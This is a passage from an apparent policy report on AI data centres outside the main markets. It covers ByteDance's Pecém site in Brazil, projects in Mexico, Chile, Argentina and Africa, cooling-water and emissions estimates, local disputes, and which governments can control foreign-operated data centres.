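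Construction began in January 2026. By September, workers had finished the structure of the first of two buildings, each covering more than 70,000 square metres, and were about to install the electrical and mechanical equipment. Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026) reports that the site will initially have 200 MW of computing capacity, all contracted to ByteDance, and is planned to start in July 2027. The 300 MW figure presumably includes cooling and other overheads.

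If the computers at Pecém ran at full load all year, they would use about 1.75 TWh, more than all the data centres in Central and South America used in 2024. The IEA's forecast for the region implies growth of only 1.6 TWh by 2030. If Pecém opens on schedule and fills up, that forecast will almost certainly be too low.

Omnia, the Brazilian company that builds and will operate the site, belongs to the investment group Pátria. Monteiro (2026), in *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok*, describes the renewable energy company Casa dos Ventos as Omnia's partner and puts planned investment at 200 billion reais (roughly $37 billion) by 2035. However, Linhares (2026), in the newspaper column *A grande caixa preta da campanha eleitoral do Ceará*, states that ByteDance bought the project company, ExportData, in January 2026. Both accounts could be right if Omnia owns the buildings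 and ByteDance's company holds the computers and the export-zone rights.

The $37 billion is planned investment, and the financing for the current phase is incomplete. Omnia is seeking a $1.2 billion loan from banks including BNP Paribas, Citigroup, Santander, Bank of China and ICBC. Ximenes reports that the lenders expected to finish the deal in November 2026 but stopped to reassess the risks after the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bought by Brazilian companies. Brazilian federal prosecutors are also suing to block operation until the authorities consult a nearby Indigenous community and complete a full environmental study. Construction continues, presumably with other funding, while the loan remains unapproved.

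Other Brazilian projects are further from completion. ByteDance is considering a larger second phase at Pecém and is looking for developers. Diário do Nordeste's *Por que o Ceará pode virar uma potência mundial de data centers* (2026) counts ten more very large projects in the area. In the neighbouring state of Piauí, the government's SoberanIA project has reserved 500 MW for a "sovereign AI factory", with the Brazilian company Scala as its main infrastructure partner. The reservation covers power but not chips, and at Abu Dhabi's prices 500 MW would cost about $19 billion.

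### Mexico, Chile and Argentina

Most of the working capacity in Latin America is in ordinary cloud regions, each a group of data centres from which one provider sells storage, software and computing over the internet. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) counts 17 regions in Latin America from six large providers, up from eight regions in 2023. That is 7% of the world's 238, though the count does not reflect the regions' size.

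Mexico's data centres cluster in Querétaro, a state north-west of Mexico City, where Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have all paid for and opened cloud regions. Amazon opened its region in January 2025 and said it would invest more than $5 billion in Mexico over 15 years. Spread evenly, that is about $330 million a year, enough for 9 MW of AI capacity annually at Abu Dhabi's prices, so it makes more sense as spending on a general cloud business. In September 2025 the US developer CloudHQ announced plans for a larger campus in Querétaro, with six data centres for tenants and a budget of $4.8 billion.

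Chile's market is similar but smaller. Microsoft opened a cloud region there in 2025, joining Google and Oracle. Amazon has announced a $4 billion region, which S&P Global still listed as an intention in February 2026. The existing sites serve businesses and public bodies. They can run AI models for local users but are too small to train the largest ones.

Argentina has the most ambitious plan but has made the least progress. On 10 October 2025, a fortnight before midterm elections, President Javier Milei's office celebrated Stargate Argentina, a proposed 500 MW data centre in Patagonia costing up to $25 billion. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, a little-known Argentine company. Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not plan to invest, but would buy computing time from the finished site, while Sur Energy would raise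 the capital from investment funds.

Sur Energy's co-founder, Emiliano Kargieman, said construction would begin in 2026 and the first capacity would be running by early 2027. He also said the investment would be impossible without RIGI, Argentina's package of tax and currency benefits for large projects. By May 2026 the government had approved 17 RIGI projects and was evaluating 23 more, but Stargate was in neither group, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT?* (2026). In August, Kargieman said there was still no definitive contract with OpenAI. Without a chosen site, financing or a definitive contract, the project cannot open in early 2027.

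Other developers in Patagonia are also looking for investors. FlexDomes proposes 120 MW for $1.4 billion, and the Polish company Green Capital proposes up to 300 MW for $3 billion. That is $10–12 million per megawatt, against $50 million for Stargate Argentina, so the budgets almost certainly exclude AI chips, which a tenant would have to supply. Jungco reports that Pampa Energía's prospective customers want pilots of 20–40 MW as a first step towards its 500 MW. That scale seems more believable for the next few years.

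### Africa

South Africa is Africa's largest data-centre market and the only African country where the six providers in S&P Global's count had opened cloud regions by January 2026. Oracle plans one region in Kenya and two in Morocco. It generally rents space from colocation companies, so it can open a region without building a new campus. Foreign companies have announced more than $5 billion of data-centre investment in South Africa since 2020, and a similar amount in Nigeria.

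The main African-owned AI project comes from Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa. Cassava is deploying 12,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, and linking the sites with its own fibre network. Computer Weekly cites an Nvidia estimate that the continent previously had only about 80 Nvidia chips. That figure is hard to believe if it includes older models and chips in foreign companies' clouds, but advanced chips were certainly scarce.

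Cassava said in 2025 that the first 3,000 of its 12,000 chips would go to South Africa and that the rest would follow over three to four years. The total is therefore a plan for about 2028 or 2029, not a count of chips already working. In servers like the eight-chip Nvidia system, all 12,000 would draw about 15 MW. This is less than a tenth of the computing capacity planned for the first phase at Pecém, but it would matter a lot to African researchers and start-ups, who otherwise have to rent computing power from Europe or the United States.

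Kenya's best-known project would be much larger if built as planned. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi campus, announced a $1 billion package for the country, whose main component was a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. G42 and its partners would build it, and Microsoft would sell cloud services from it. The first phase would have 100 MW of capacity and could later expand to 1 GW, about as much as all of Kenya's geothermal plants can generate.

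The companies aimed to open within two years of signing final agreements. S&P Global's February 2026 review found that Oracle's planned regions would be the six providers' first in Africa outside South Africa, so Microsoft had not opened one in Kenya by then. The budget is also too small for the project described. A billion dollars could roughly cover a 100 MW building at Patagonian prices, but at Abu Dhabi prices it would buy chips for only about a quarter of that capacity. Olkaria belongs with the declared projects until there is a final contract and visible construction.

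The proposed Africa AI Fund is at an even earlier stage. At a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025, African governments backed the idea of a $60 billion fund that would combine public, private and philanthropic money. Their declaration did not oblige any of them to pay a particular share. The proposed sum is nearly twice the total foreign data-centre investment announced for Africa in the previous decade. At Abu Dhabi's cost per gigawatt, it would buy about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity, but the fund's backers also want to finance research, skills and start-ups.

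### Chinese operators and suppliers

Chinese companies announced $54 billion of data-centre projects abroad in 2025, including $41 billion in Brazil, according to Aykut and colleagues. Their longer table, which ends in September 2025, shows only $6 billion going to Latin America from all of East Asia and the Pacific. Most of the Brazilian total must therefore have been announced after September, and ByteDance's plan of roughly $37 billion probably accounts for nearly all of it. ByteDance's decisions at Pecém could determine whether China is a leading investor in Latin American data centres or a minor one.

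Chinese companies have a more modest presence elsewhere. Alibaba opened a cloud region in Mexico in 2025. Huawei sells cloud services from Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa and Egypt, though S&P Global's count of six providers omits this important competitor. Huawei also supplied government data centres in Kenya and Senegal, with Chinese loans. These hold mostly ordinary servers for public records and websites. They would matter more to AI governance if Huawei installed many of its own AI chips in them, because the US government would then have no leverage over them.

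### Which sites could train large models

Pecém is the only site under construction in either region that clearly has the power for a very large training run. If ByteDance filled its 200 MW with Nvidia's GB300 chips, it would have the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, about the same as the first two Abu Dhabi buildings. Running for 90 days at 40% of top speed, the chips could complete roughly 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. ByteDance would need to obtain the chips, and the buildings would need suitable cooling and fast links between chips. ByteDance says it is not building the site for AI training. Ximenes reports that the US rules exempt cheaper chips of the kind social media companies normally use, so Pecém could plausibly run TikTok without the most advanced hardware.

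For 3,000 H100s at one Cassava site, the same calculation gives about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days. This is enough to train a useful model in African languages, but far below the largest training runs, which had passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2025. Adding the chips in the other four countries would increase capacity less than proportionally, because links between distant sites are slow. The cloud regions in Querétaro, Santiago and Johannesburg mainly serve businesses, and their AI work is mostly running or adapting existing models.

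A data centre that is large today may soon be small compared with the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a 14-month delay cuts a project's capacity relative to the record to a quarter of what it would have been. Stargate Argentina and Olkaria could both hold enough chips for serious training if their developers ever built them at full size, but each year of delay makes a frontier training run there less likely.

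A data centre that never trains a model can still affect how much training its owner does elsewhere. If ByteDance moves TikTok's foreign traffic to Pecém, it can use the chips that handled that traffic at its other sites for other work, including training. An inspector could therefore find that Pecém runs only video recommendations and still learn little about ByteDance's training capacity.

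## Water, electricity and local opposition

At full load, the 200 MW of computers planned for Pecém will give off as much heat as 200,000 one-kilowatt electric heaters. The way an AI data centre removes its heat largely determines how much water it takes, and also affects how much electricity it uses. Neighbours often object to the water and electricity use, and both depend on permits or contracts that a host state can refuse.

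### Cooling

In evaporative cooling, hot water from the building trickles down through a tower while fans blow air past it, and the part that evaporates carries heat away. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so removing the heat from 1 kWh of computing takes about 1.5 litres. Operators also have to drain and replace some of the remaining water before minerals build up in it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 1.8 to 3.0 litres per kWh of IT load in hot climates.

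In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates between the servers and outdoor equipment that passes the heat to the air, as a car radiator does. After the first fill, the loop needs little new water. But on a hot day the outside air may be barely cooler than the liquid, so the operator has to run chillers, which are large refrigerators. The trade body Brasscom, cited in Dialogue Earth's *‘AI for whom?’*, says about 80% of Brazilian data centres already use closed loops.

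Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, explains that AI sites are moving towards liquid cooling because air alone can't cool a rack of servers that draws more than about 20–30 kW, which is now common. The two main methods are to immerse the servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity and to pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. Both methods only move heat away from the chips, and if the operator then sends that heat to an evaporative tower, the site uses about as much water as before. Liquid cooling does make the tower easier to avoid, because the liquid can run warmer than the air in a server hall and so can give up heat even to hot outside air.

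Suppose replacing evaporative towers with dry equipment raises a site's PUE from 1.2 to 1.4. For each kilowatt-hour of computing, the site then uses at least 1.8 litres less water but draws an extra 0.2 kWh from the grid. A coal-fired power station with cooling towers evaporates roughly 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, so generating the extra electricity there would use about 0.4 litres. The change still saves water overall, but it adds to emissions and moves some of the water use to the power station.

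### One cluster in four countries

Three formulas cover most of what a planner needs for a first estimate:

site electricity = IT load × hours × PUE

water = IT load × hours × WUE

emissions = site electricity × grid carbon intensity

Syed and colleagues estimate the electricity and water use of a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 H100s. The chips fill 128 servers that draw up to 10.2 kW each, or 1.31 MW in total. Running at full power, the servers would use 11.4 million kWh a year. With evaporative cooling in the UAE, the cluster would use 20.6 to 34.3 million litres of water a year. With immersion cooling, it would use 0.57 million litres, or about 0.05 litres per kWh of server electricity.

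For emissions, the paper's main scenario uses a PUE of 1.8, which brings site electricity to 20.6 million kWh. The table shows the results for four countries. I derived the WUE column from the paper's water totals.

| Country | Water, evaporative cooling (million litres a year) | Implied WUE (litres per kWh) | Grid carbon intensity (g CO<sub>2</sub> per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO<sub>2</sub> a year) |
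|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 34.3 | 3.0 | 467.5 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 2.8 | 696.1 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 2.0 | 670.1 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1.2 | 95.4 | 1,964 |

Only the carbon column is reliable enough for ranking countries. The grids' carbon intensity differs by a factor of seven, which outweighs any plausible difference in cooling. The water column partly reflects the paper's assumptions, and its figure for Kenya, 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, is below the range the paper cites. Syed and colleagues use national or regional averages and describe their results as order-of-magnitude estimates. Their power figures seem more likely to be upper bounds than the lower bounds they claim, because 10.2 kW is a server's maximum draw and few clusters run at full load all year. The assumed PUE of 1.8 is also pessimistic for a large new site, and using 1.2 would cut every emissions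 figure in the table by a third.

Comparisons with household use need care. Syed and colleagues equate the UAE cluster's 34.3 million litres with the needs of 940 people. They also repeat a claim that a 1 MW data centre uses 25.5 million litres a year, "enough for the daily needs of 300,000 people". That volume would supply 300,000 people for one day, or about 820 people for a year.

Their figure for India as a whole, 150 billion litres for 271 data centres in 2024, is harder to believe. If all that water went to cooling, at 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, computing would have used 75 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. The International Energy Agency's figures leave only about 62 TWh for all countries outside the United States, China and Europe combined. The total may include water used at power stations, or it may be too high.

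### From one cluster to a gigawatt

A site with 1 GW of IT load, roughly the scale of Stargate UAE, would use 8.76 billion kWh a year for computing at full load. Evaporative cooling, at 1.8 to 3.0 litres per kWh, would take 15.8 to 26.3 billion litres of water a year. Immersion cooling, at 0.05 litres per kWh, would take about 0.44 billion litres.

The upper figure is 72 million litres a day. Syed and colleagues put water use in the UAE at over 500 litres per person per day, or about 5.5 billion litres for 11 million people, so the site would add about 1.3%. Five such sites would add 6.5%. Electricity is a much larger burden for the UAE, because the full 5 GW campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand.

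Much of the Gulf's water comes from desalination, and Syed and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which more computing needs more cooling water, more desalination and so more energy. The effect is real but small. A modern reverse-osmosis plant uses 3–4 kWh per cubic metre, so producing the 3 litres that cool 1 kWh of computing takes about 0.01 kWh, or 1% of the energy the computing uses. Older thermal plants need several times as much. At around a dollar per cubic metre, the gigawatt site's water would cost some $26 million a year, which is trivial compared with construction costs of about $38 billion. A Gulf operator will therefore save water only for a reason other than price, such as a regulation or a shortage of desalination capacity.

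With a PUE of 1.2, the same gigawatt of computing would emit about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on India's grid, 4.9 million on the UAE's and 1 million on Kenya's. The Kenyan figure is unrealistic because the country's peak demand is only a little over 2 GW. A customer of this size would need new power stations, and its emissions would depend on what those stations burned. National averages are adequate for estimating the emissions of a 2 MW cluster, but not of a site large enough to change the grid.

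None of these totals includes water used at power stations. On a coal-heavy grid, this can exceed the water used on site. For example, if a data centre has a PUE of 1.8 and the power station uses 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour generated, each kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment requires 3.6 litres at the power station. Wind and solar farms use almost no water. It makes sense to count power-station water separately because it often comes from a different river basin under a different regulator.

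### Can a country have all three?

Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can simultaneously maximise AI sovereignty, minimise environmental impact and keep resources affordable for its citizens. They call this a trilemma. In their account, the UAE gains sovereignty with an extreme environmental impact, while India gains some sovereignty with a growing burden. Bangladesh has ambition but lacks infrastructure, and Kenya has a low environmental impact but little compute.

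Four cases can't establish that something is impossible, and by the paper's own figures Sweden may be an exception. Syed and colleagues mention it as a place to send work abroad, because the cluster would emit only 412 tonnes a year there. A Swedish-owned cluster in the country would emit the same, could manage with very little cooling water, and would use a tiny share of the national electricity supply. High water use is avoidable even in the desert. The paper reports that XDS Datacentres runs immersion-cooled sites in Riyadh and Jeddah that use no water for cooling.

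The claim also depends heavily on the word "maximise". Any cluster uses some electricity, so the way to minimise environmental impact is to build nothing, and on that reading the claim is true but not very informative. The UAE is a doubtful example of maximum sovereignty, because it depends on American operators and chip licences.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a poor country with a weak grid can't build a lot of compute quickly without leaving others short of electricity. Syed and colleagues argue that each megawatt for a data centre is a megawatt that homes, hospitals and farms can't use. In Bangladesh, where power rationing is common, that is a fair description of the short run. The argument is less convincing for many of the 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who have no electricity, because they live far from any power line and cancelling a data centre would not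 connect them. A big, steady customer can also help finance new power plants. Still, the local benefits may be small. The paper cites a $300 million US government investment in Africa Data Centres that created 31.3 MW of capacity and about 100 direct jobs.

The paper's preferred solution is "frugal AI", such as adapting an existing model rather than training a new one. Adapting a model on eight chips for a week uses about one forty-thousandth of the energy of training a frontier model on 25,000 chips for 90 days. This is sensible advice for most countries, but it depends on someone else having done the expensive training, so a country that follows it saves water and power partly by accepting less sovereignty.

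### Disputes in Chile, Uruguay, Mexico and India

Google's planned $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, received its first approval in early 2020, during a long drought. The design relied on 7.6 million litres of water a day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. At 1.8 to 3.0 litres per kilowatt-hour, that much water could cool an IT load of 105–175 MW. $200 million would pay for far less capacity than that, so the water figure was probably a maximum for peak days or later expansion. Google held rights to three wells in the city's central aquifer.

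The municipality and 14 residents challenged the approval in December 2020. The litigation database Climate Case Chart records that Google proposed air-cooled condensers in February 2022, which would have ended its use of the wells. The municipality and 13 of the residents then withdrew, but one resident continued the case. In February 2024 an environmental court partly upheld the claim against the original, water-cooled project and ordered the authorities to reassess its effect on the aquifer, taking climate change into account. In response, more than four years after the first approval, Google promised to redesign the project with air cooling and restart the approval process, according to heise's *Potential environmental impact*.

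A similar dispute in Uruguay ended with construction. Google's first design for Canelones, near Montevideo, also called for 7.6 million litres of water a day, in this case drinking water. The figure became public after a researcher, Daniel Pena, sued the environment ministry to obtain it, and it caused an outcry during the severe drought of 2023. Google switched to air cooling, reduced the size of the project and began building in 2024. The figure is about two million US gallons, so both designs may have used the same round allowance.

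Opponents have achieved less in Querétaro, a Mexican state with severe droughts and overused aquifers. The large US cloud companies have opened cloud regions there despite campaigners' objections to the growth of data centres. Companies and state officials reply that modern sites recirculate water or cool with air, but little site-by-site data is public, so these claims are hard to check.

In India, Google's campus at Visakhapatnam drew objections soon after it was announced in October 2025. Farmers contested the state's terms for acquiring land, and the Human Rights Forum, a civil liberties group, criticised the project's water and power needs and its subsidies. The Andhra Pradesh government defended the project and continued with it.

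### The Anacé and the Pecém project

The Anacé, an Indigenous people who live around the Pecém site in Ceará, have long claimed the land. In August 2025, protesters occupied the state environmental agency, Semace, and the Anacé asked federal prosecutors to halt the project. Their leaders say the authorities violated their right under an international agreement to be consulted and ignored their concerns about water.

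TikTok and Casa dos Ventos told Dialogue Earth that the closed cooling loop would hold about 5 million litres and that the site would use 20,000 to 30,000 litres a day, a tenth of it for cooling. Evaporative cooling for 200 MW would need 8.6 to 14.4 million litres a day, so by the companies' figures the design would cut water use by more than 99%.

In November 2025, however, Intercept Brasil reported in *Brazil* (2025) that the state had authorised Casa dos Ventos to take 7.3 times as much water as it had originally declared. The surrounding municipality, Caucaia, had declared a drought emergency in 16 of the previous 21 years. Casa dos Ventos replied that the licences set a maximum flow for the wells, that its expected consumption had not changed, and that it had applied for two licences to have a backup. Semace likewise called the volume a regulatory quota that the company did not have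 to use.

If the declared volume was 20,000 to 30,000 litres a day, the licence allows roughly 150,000 to 220,000. Even that is under 3% of what evaporative cooling would use. The procedure therefore seems a stronger objection than the volume. Officials had classed the project as low-impact, so the state water agency relied on the applicant's own declaration that the source could meet the demand, even though drought is normal there.

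Chief Roberto Anacé also expects an electricity shortage once the data centre runs at full capacity. The companies say new wind farms will supply it, but Dialogue Earth found that these were still being planned. Canal Solar reports that Casa dos Ventos will build wind and solar farms exclusively for the site. Even if these farms generated as much electricity over a year as the site uses, it could still need power from the grid on calm nights. The site's plans allow cooling and other overheads to use up to half as much power as the computers, which is consistent with a design that uses more electricity to save water.

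Official bodies have taken opposing sides. In December 2025 the federal Indigenous agency, Funai, asked Semace to suspend the installation licence, according to Folha de São Paulo's *Brazil* (2025). Construction began the next month. In July 2026 a mission from the National Human Rights Council visited Anacé communities to investigate possible violations, according to Brasil de Fato's *Missão do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos investiga impactos socioambientais e territoriais* (2026). Days later, Ceará's legislature approved a special licensing procedure for data centres. According to TeleSíntese's *Ceará envia projeto para criar marco ambiental para data centers* (2026), the bill classifies projects by size and is meant to give investors legal certainty.

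Federal prosecutors and public defenders announced their lawsuit in September 2026. According to Monteiro, they are seeking monitoring of water, the power system and noise, in addition to the consultation and the full impact study, and have asked the court to bar Semace from issuing an operating licence in the meantime. Omnia's regional director told Diário do Nordeste that these demands concern only the operating phase and should not delay the July 2027 opening. That is optimistic, since a finished data centre earns nothing without an operating licence. Four civil society groups, including the consumer institute Idec, went further than the prosecutors and called for an immediate halt to construction, according to Fischer (2026), in *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok*. The case was still open in mid-September.

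### What permits and meters give the host state

Requiring an environmental permit lets a government delay a data centre and obtain information about it. Chile's assessment of ST5, a data centre in Santiago owned by the colocation company Equinix, shows the usual sequence. According to *Califica Ambientalmente el proyecto “Datacenter ST5”* (2025), by the Comisión de Evaluación de la Región Metropolitana de Santiago, officials accepted a declaration for review in April 2024, and the company provided additional information in November 2024 and March 2025. The decision came in April 2025, about a year after the review began. In January 2026, Chile's environmental assessment service published a guide to the components and impacts of data centres, which should help officials ask better questions.

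Permits also limit what an operator can do later. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, points out that a facility cannot run at full capacity in peak summer if it exhausts its water permit, and cannot take on more work if its grid connection is saturated. At Pecém, 30,000 litres a day would support only about 0.7 MW of computing with evaporative cooling. If someone checks the water meter, the operator could not switch to this method, which uses more water, to save electricity without being noticed.

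Brazil has attached a water limit to a tax break. The original Redata measure lapsed in February 2026 without a vote, but Congress passed a new version, which became law on 15 September, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026* (2026). To qualify, a data centre must use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for cooling, measured annually. This matches the immersion figure in Syed and colleagues' model and rules out ordinary evaporative cooling. The energy condition is looser. Senators changed "clean or renewable" sources to "renewable or low-emission" ones, and Política por Inteiro's *Data Centers* (2026) warns that this could let in fossil gas. A company could then meet the water limit with energy-intensive chillers and run them on gas. The Redata limit may not apply to Pecém, because it receives its tax relief through the export zone.

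A host state can use utility data to estimate roughly how much computing a site does. If the 1,024-chip cluster's annual electricity bill shows 20.6 million kWh and its PUE is 1.8, the computers used 11.4 million kWh, an average of 1.31 MW. An official who knows the type of chip can then estimate how many are running. Dividing a site's water use by its WUE also gives the computers' electricity use, but only where cooling accounts for most of the water. At Pecém it accounts for a tenth, so the water meter would reveal little about the computers. Neither meter shows whether the chips are training a model or serving one.

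Grid contracts give the host more direct control. They set the maximum power a site may draw and can let the utility reduce supply during a shortage. An operator that runs its own power plant, as Reliance plans to do at Jamnagar, is less exposed to these limits, although the plant needs its own permits.

How much of this information reaches the public or a foreign government depends on local law and how willing officials are to apply it. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that Semace, in Ceará, cited commercial confidentiality when it refused to release further details of an early licence. Brazil's 2025 licensing law makes public access to all licensing studies and documents a guiding principle (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025).

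A host state's bargaining power is probably greatest just before a site opens, when the investor has spent the money but still needs an operating licence. Once it opens, closing it can hurt local customers as well as the owner. Pecém is an exception, since a Brazilian court could keep it shut without interrupting TikTok in Brazil.

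## Which governments can give orders to a data centre

Most data centres with a foreign operator are subject to two governments, each with powers that the other lacks. A Brazilian court can keep the Pecém data centre shut, but it can't easily make ByteDance's headquarters in Beijing explain what the data centre's computers are doing. The Chinese government could probably get that explanation, but it has no police in Ceará to enforce orders at the site.

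### Territory and nationality

International law distinguishes between making a rule for someone and enforcing it. A state can base its rules on territory or nationality, and Richardson and colleagues note that territory covers conduct with substantial effects inside a country as well as conduct that takes place there. Enforcement is much more limited, because a state's police and courts may not act on another state's soil without its consent. If Google disobeyed an American order about its campus at Visakhapatnam, the US government could not send marshals to India, but it could fine the company or prosecute its managers in California.

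A large cloud company usually sets up a local subsidiary in each country to sign contracts, employ staff and often own the building. The subsidiary is legally a national of the host state, even if an American parent owns all of it. The home state can order the parent to instruct the subsidiary, but the host state's courts can order the subsidiary to do the opposite.

### Four different powers

"Control" of a data centre can mean the power to obtain data from it, learn who uses its chips, restrict a particular customer, or shut off the service. A government may have one of these powers without the others, though people often conflate them.

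The best-known US law on foreign data centres, the CLOUD Act of 2018, is about obtaining data. It grew out of a case in which Microsoft argued that a US warrant didn't reach emails it stored in Dublin. An appeals court agreed in 2016, and Congress changed the law while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Cloud providers under US jurisdiction must now comply with a valid warrant for data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. A foreign company that does enough business in the United States can also fall under the law. Richardson and colleagues note that China also has laws requiring its companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

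Investigators could use a warrant of this kind to obtain a customer's stored files, perhaps even a model's weights. But they need a specific suspect and a specific crime, and if the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider may be able to hand over only unreadable data. The CLOUD Act doesn't let anyone force a provider to drop a customer or switch off a machine.

It is also a poor tool for learning who uses the chips. Investigators can use it to get a suspect's account records, but not to collect a list of everyone renting a large cluster. For that, a government would need a separate rule requiring cloud firms to report on big customers. A host state can demand records from the local subsidiary, but this helps only if the subsidiary has them. A landlord may know its tenant's name but nothing about the tenant's customers.

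Sanctions are the standard way to restrict a customer. The US Treasury keeps a list of people and companies that Americans may not do business with, so a company on the list can expect to lose its American cloud accounts. Most US sanctions programmes bind American companies and their foreign branches but not separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries (the main exceptions are the programmes on Iran and Cuba). In practice this gap is small, because a subsidiary usually depends on its parent's software and engineers, and the parent is not allowed to help it serve a sanctioned customer.

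Both the host government and the home state can shut a service off. The host can cut the electricity or revoke a licence, while the home state can order the parent company to withdraw its staff and software. Either step would also disrupt every bank and hospital using the site, so governments are unlikely to take it except in a crisis. Keeping a service running is much harder, because a host that takes over a building can't make foreign engineers maintain the systems inside, and a home state can't keep a site open if the host has cut the power.

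### How much compute US operators cover

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far the nationality of operators extends American jurisdiction. They searched 193 countries for projects, including planned and existing data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds. They used an AI search tool to find sources, checked each entry by hand, and found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth a combined $360 billion. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. The table shows the shares by type of operator.

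| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unidentified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but these are large. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment value at about 53%, which is slightly too high because it counts all of the American and Chinese shares. Most of the Chinese share is inside China, where those companies are domestic. Chinese-operated projects outside China make up only 1% of the total value, so the foreign share is about 49%.

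Measured by value, the only identified operators were American in 26 countries and Chinese in eight. Only five countries, including Chile, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, had both. A typical host state therefore deals with one foreign government over its data centres, and can't easily play Washington and Beijing off against each other.

To estimate American reach over the whole world's compute, the paper takes the 54% that Synergy Research Group places inside the United States and adds the American-operated share of the rest:

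0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76%.

With the AI share of 56% in place of 48%, the result is 80%. The unidentified operators matter a lot here. If every one of them were American, the US share abroad would be 48% + 36% = 84%, and the total would rise to

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.84 ≈ 93%.

About 75% of the identified operators, by value, are American. If the same were true of the unidentified operators, the total would be 88%. The paper's figure of 76% is calculated as if none of the unidentified operators were American, so it is a lower bound in this respect.

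Other weaknesses are harder to correct. The 54% appears to be a share of hyperscale capacity, judging by the title of the Synergy release the paper cites, while the 48% comes from projects of every kind. American companies dominate hyperscale computing, so their share of hyperscale capacity abroad is probably well above 48%. But the paper has little information on China, so it may overstate American reach.

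According to Epoch AI's more recent figures, 72% of AI compute is in the United States, 10% is in China and 18% is elsewhere. If US companies operate 48% of the compute elsewhere and none in China, about 81% of AI compute is on American soil or under an American operator (0.72 + 0.18 × 0.48). Even if US companies ran every site outside China, the share would be 90%, which rules out the 93% figure. Roughly 80–90% therefore seems a reasonable range.

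Investment value is a rough stand-in for compute, partly because some budgets leave out the chips. The dataset also counts planned spending, and 12% of its projects already had a serious reported setback, such as a delay, a cancellation or trouble finding customers. Many entries have no published value, and local firms may well account for a disproportionate share of these because large American companies tend to publicise their budgets.

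The data also predate nearly all the big projects in the Gulf, India and Brazil. The Abu Dhabi campus and Visakhapatnam would add to the American share, while Humain and Reliance would add to the domestic one. Pecém's planned $37 billion alone equals a tenth of the dataset's total. It would raise the Chinese share outside China from 1% to about 10% if ByteDance counts as the operator, or the domestic share from 11% to about 19% if the Brazilian company Omnia does.

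A bigger problem is that Richardson and colleagues use "operator" for any company that runs a data centre's operations or provides cloud services from it, which includes both Amazon and the colocation company Equinix. Amazon can see which account is using which chips and can disable that account, whereas Equinix can often do little more than cut off a tenant's power or lock the tenant out. An estimate of 80–90% is therefore closer to the share of compute that the US government could disrupt by giving orders to companies than to the share it could supervise.

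Companies may also disobey orders or receive conflicting ones. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host states, as it has done over data since the CLOUD Act. They still regard orders to operators as perhaps the most far-reaching American policy tool after export controls on chips, partly because an operator can act on chips that are already installed.

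### Nayara Energy

In July 2025 an Indian oil company lost access to its email because of European Union sanctions. Nayara Energy owns a refinery in Gujarat with about 8% of India's refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49% of Nayara's shares. The EU imposed sanctions on the refinery on 18 July, according to S&P Global. By 28 July Microsoft had suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts and, according to Nayara, its access to its own data.

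Nayara had bought these services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. If that is right, neither India, the host state, nor the US, Microsoft's home state, ordered it. The EU presumably had influence because Microsoft would put its large European business at risk by breaching sanctions. A government can therefore affect a foreign company's data centre outside its territory if the company has enough to lose in that government's market.

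Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. Nobody appeared for Microsoft at the first hearing, according to the record in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025). Two days later, shortly before the next hearing, Microsoft restored everything. It said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service going. The court noted that the immediate grievance was resolved, and it closed the case but left Nayara free to return. The court did not have to decide whether EU sanctions could excuse an Indian company from an Indian contract.

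That question came up in a second dispute, with the German software company SAP, which had also suspended its support in July 2025. The court at first refused to intervene. According to Outlook Business, SAP's lawyer told the court that the Indian subsidiary couldn't provide the support without its German parent, and that officials who restored it would be jailed in Germany.

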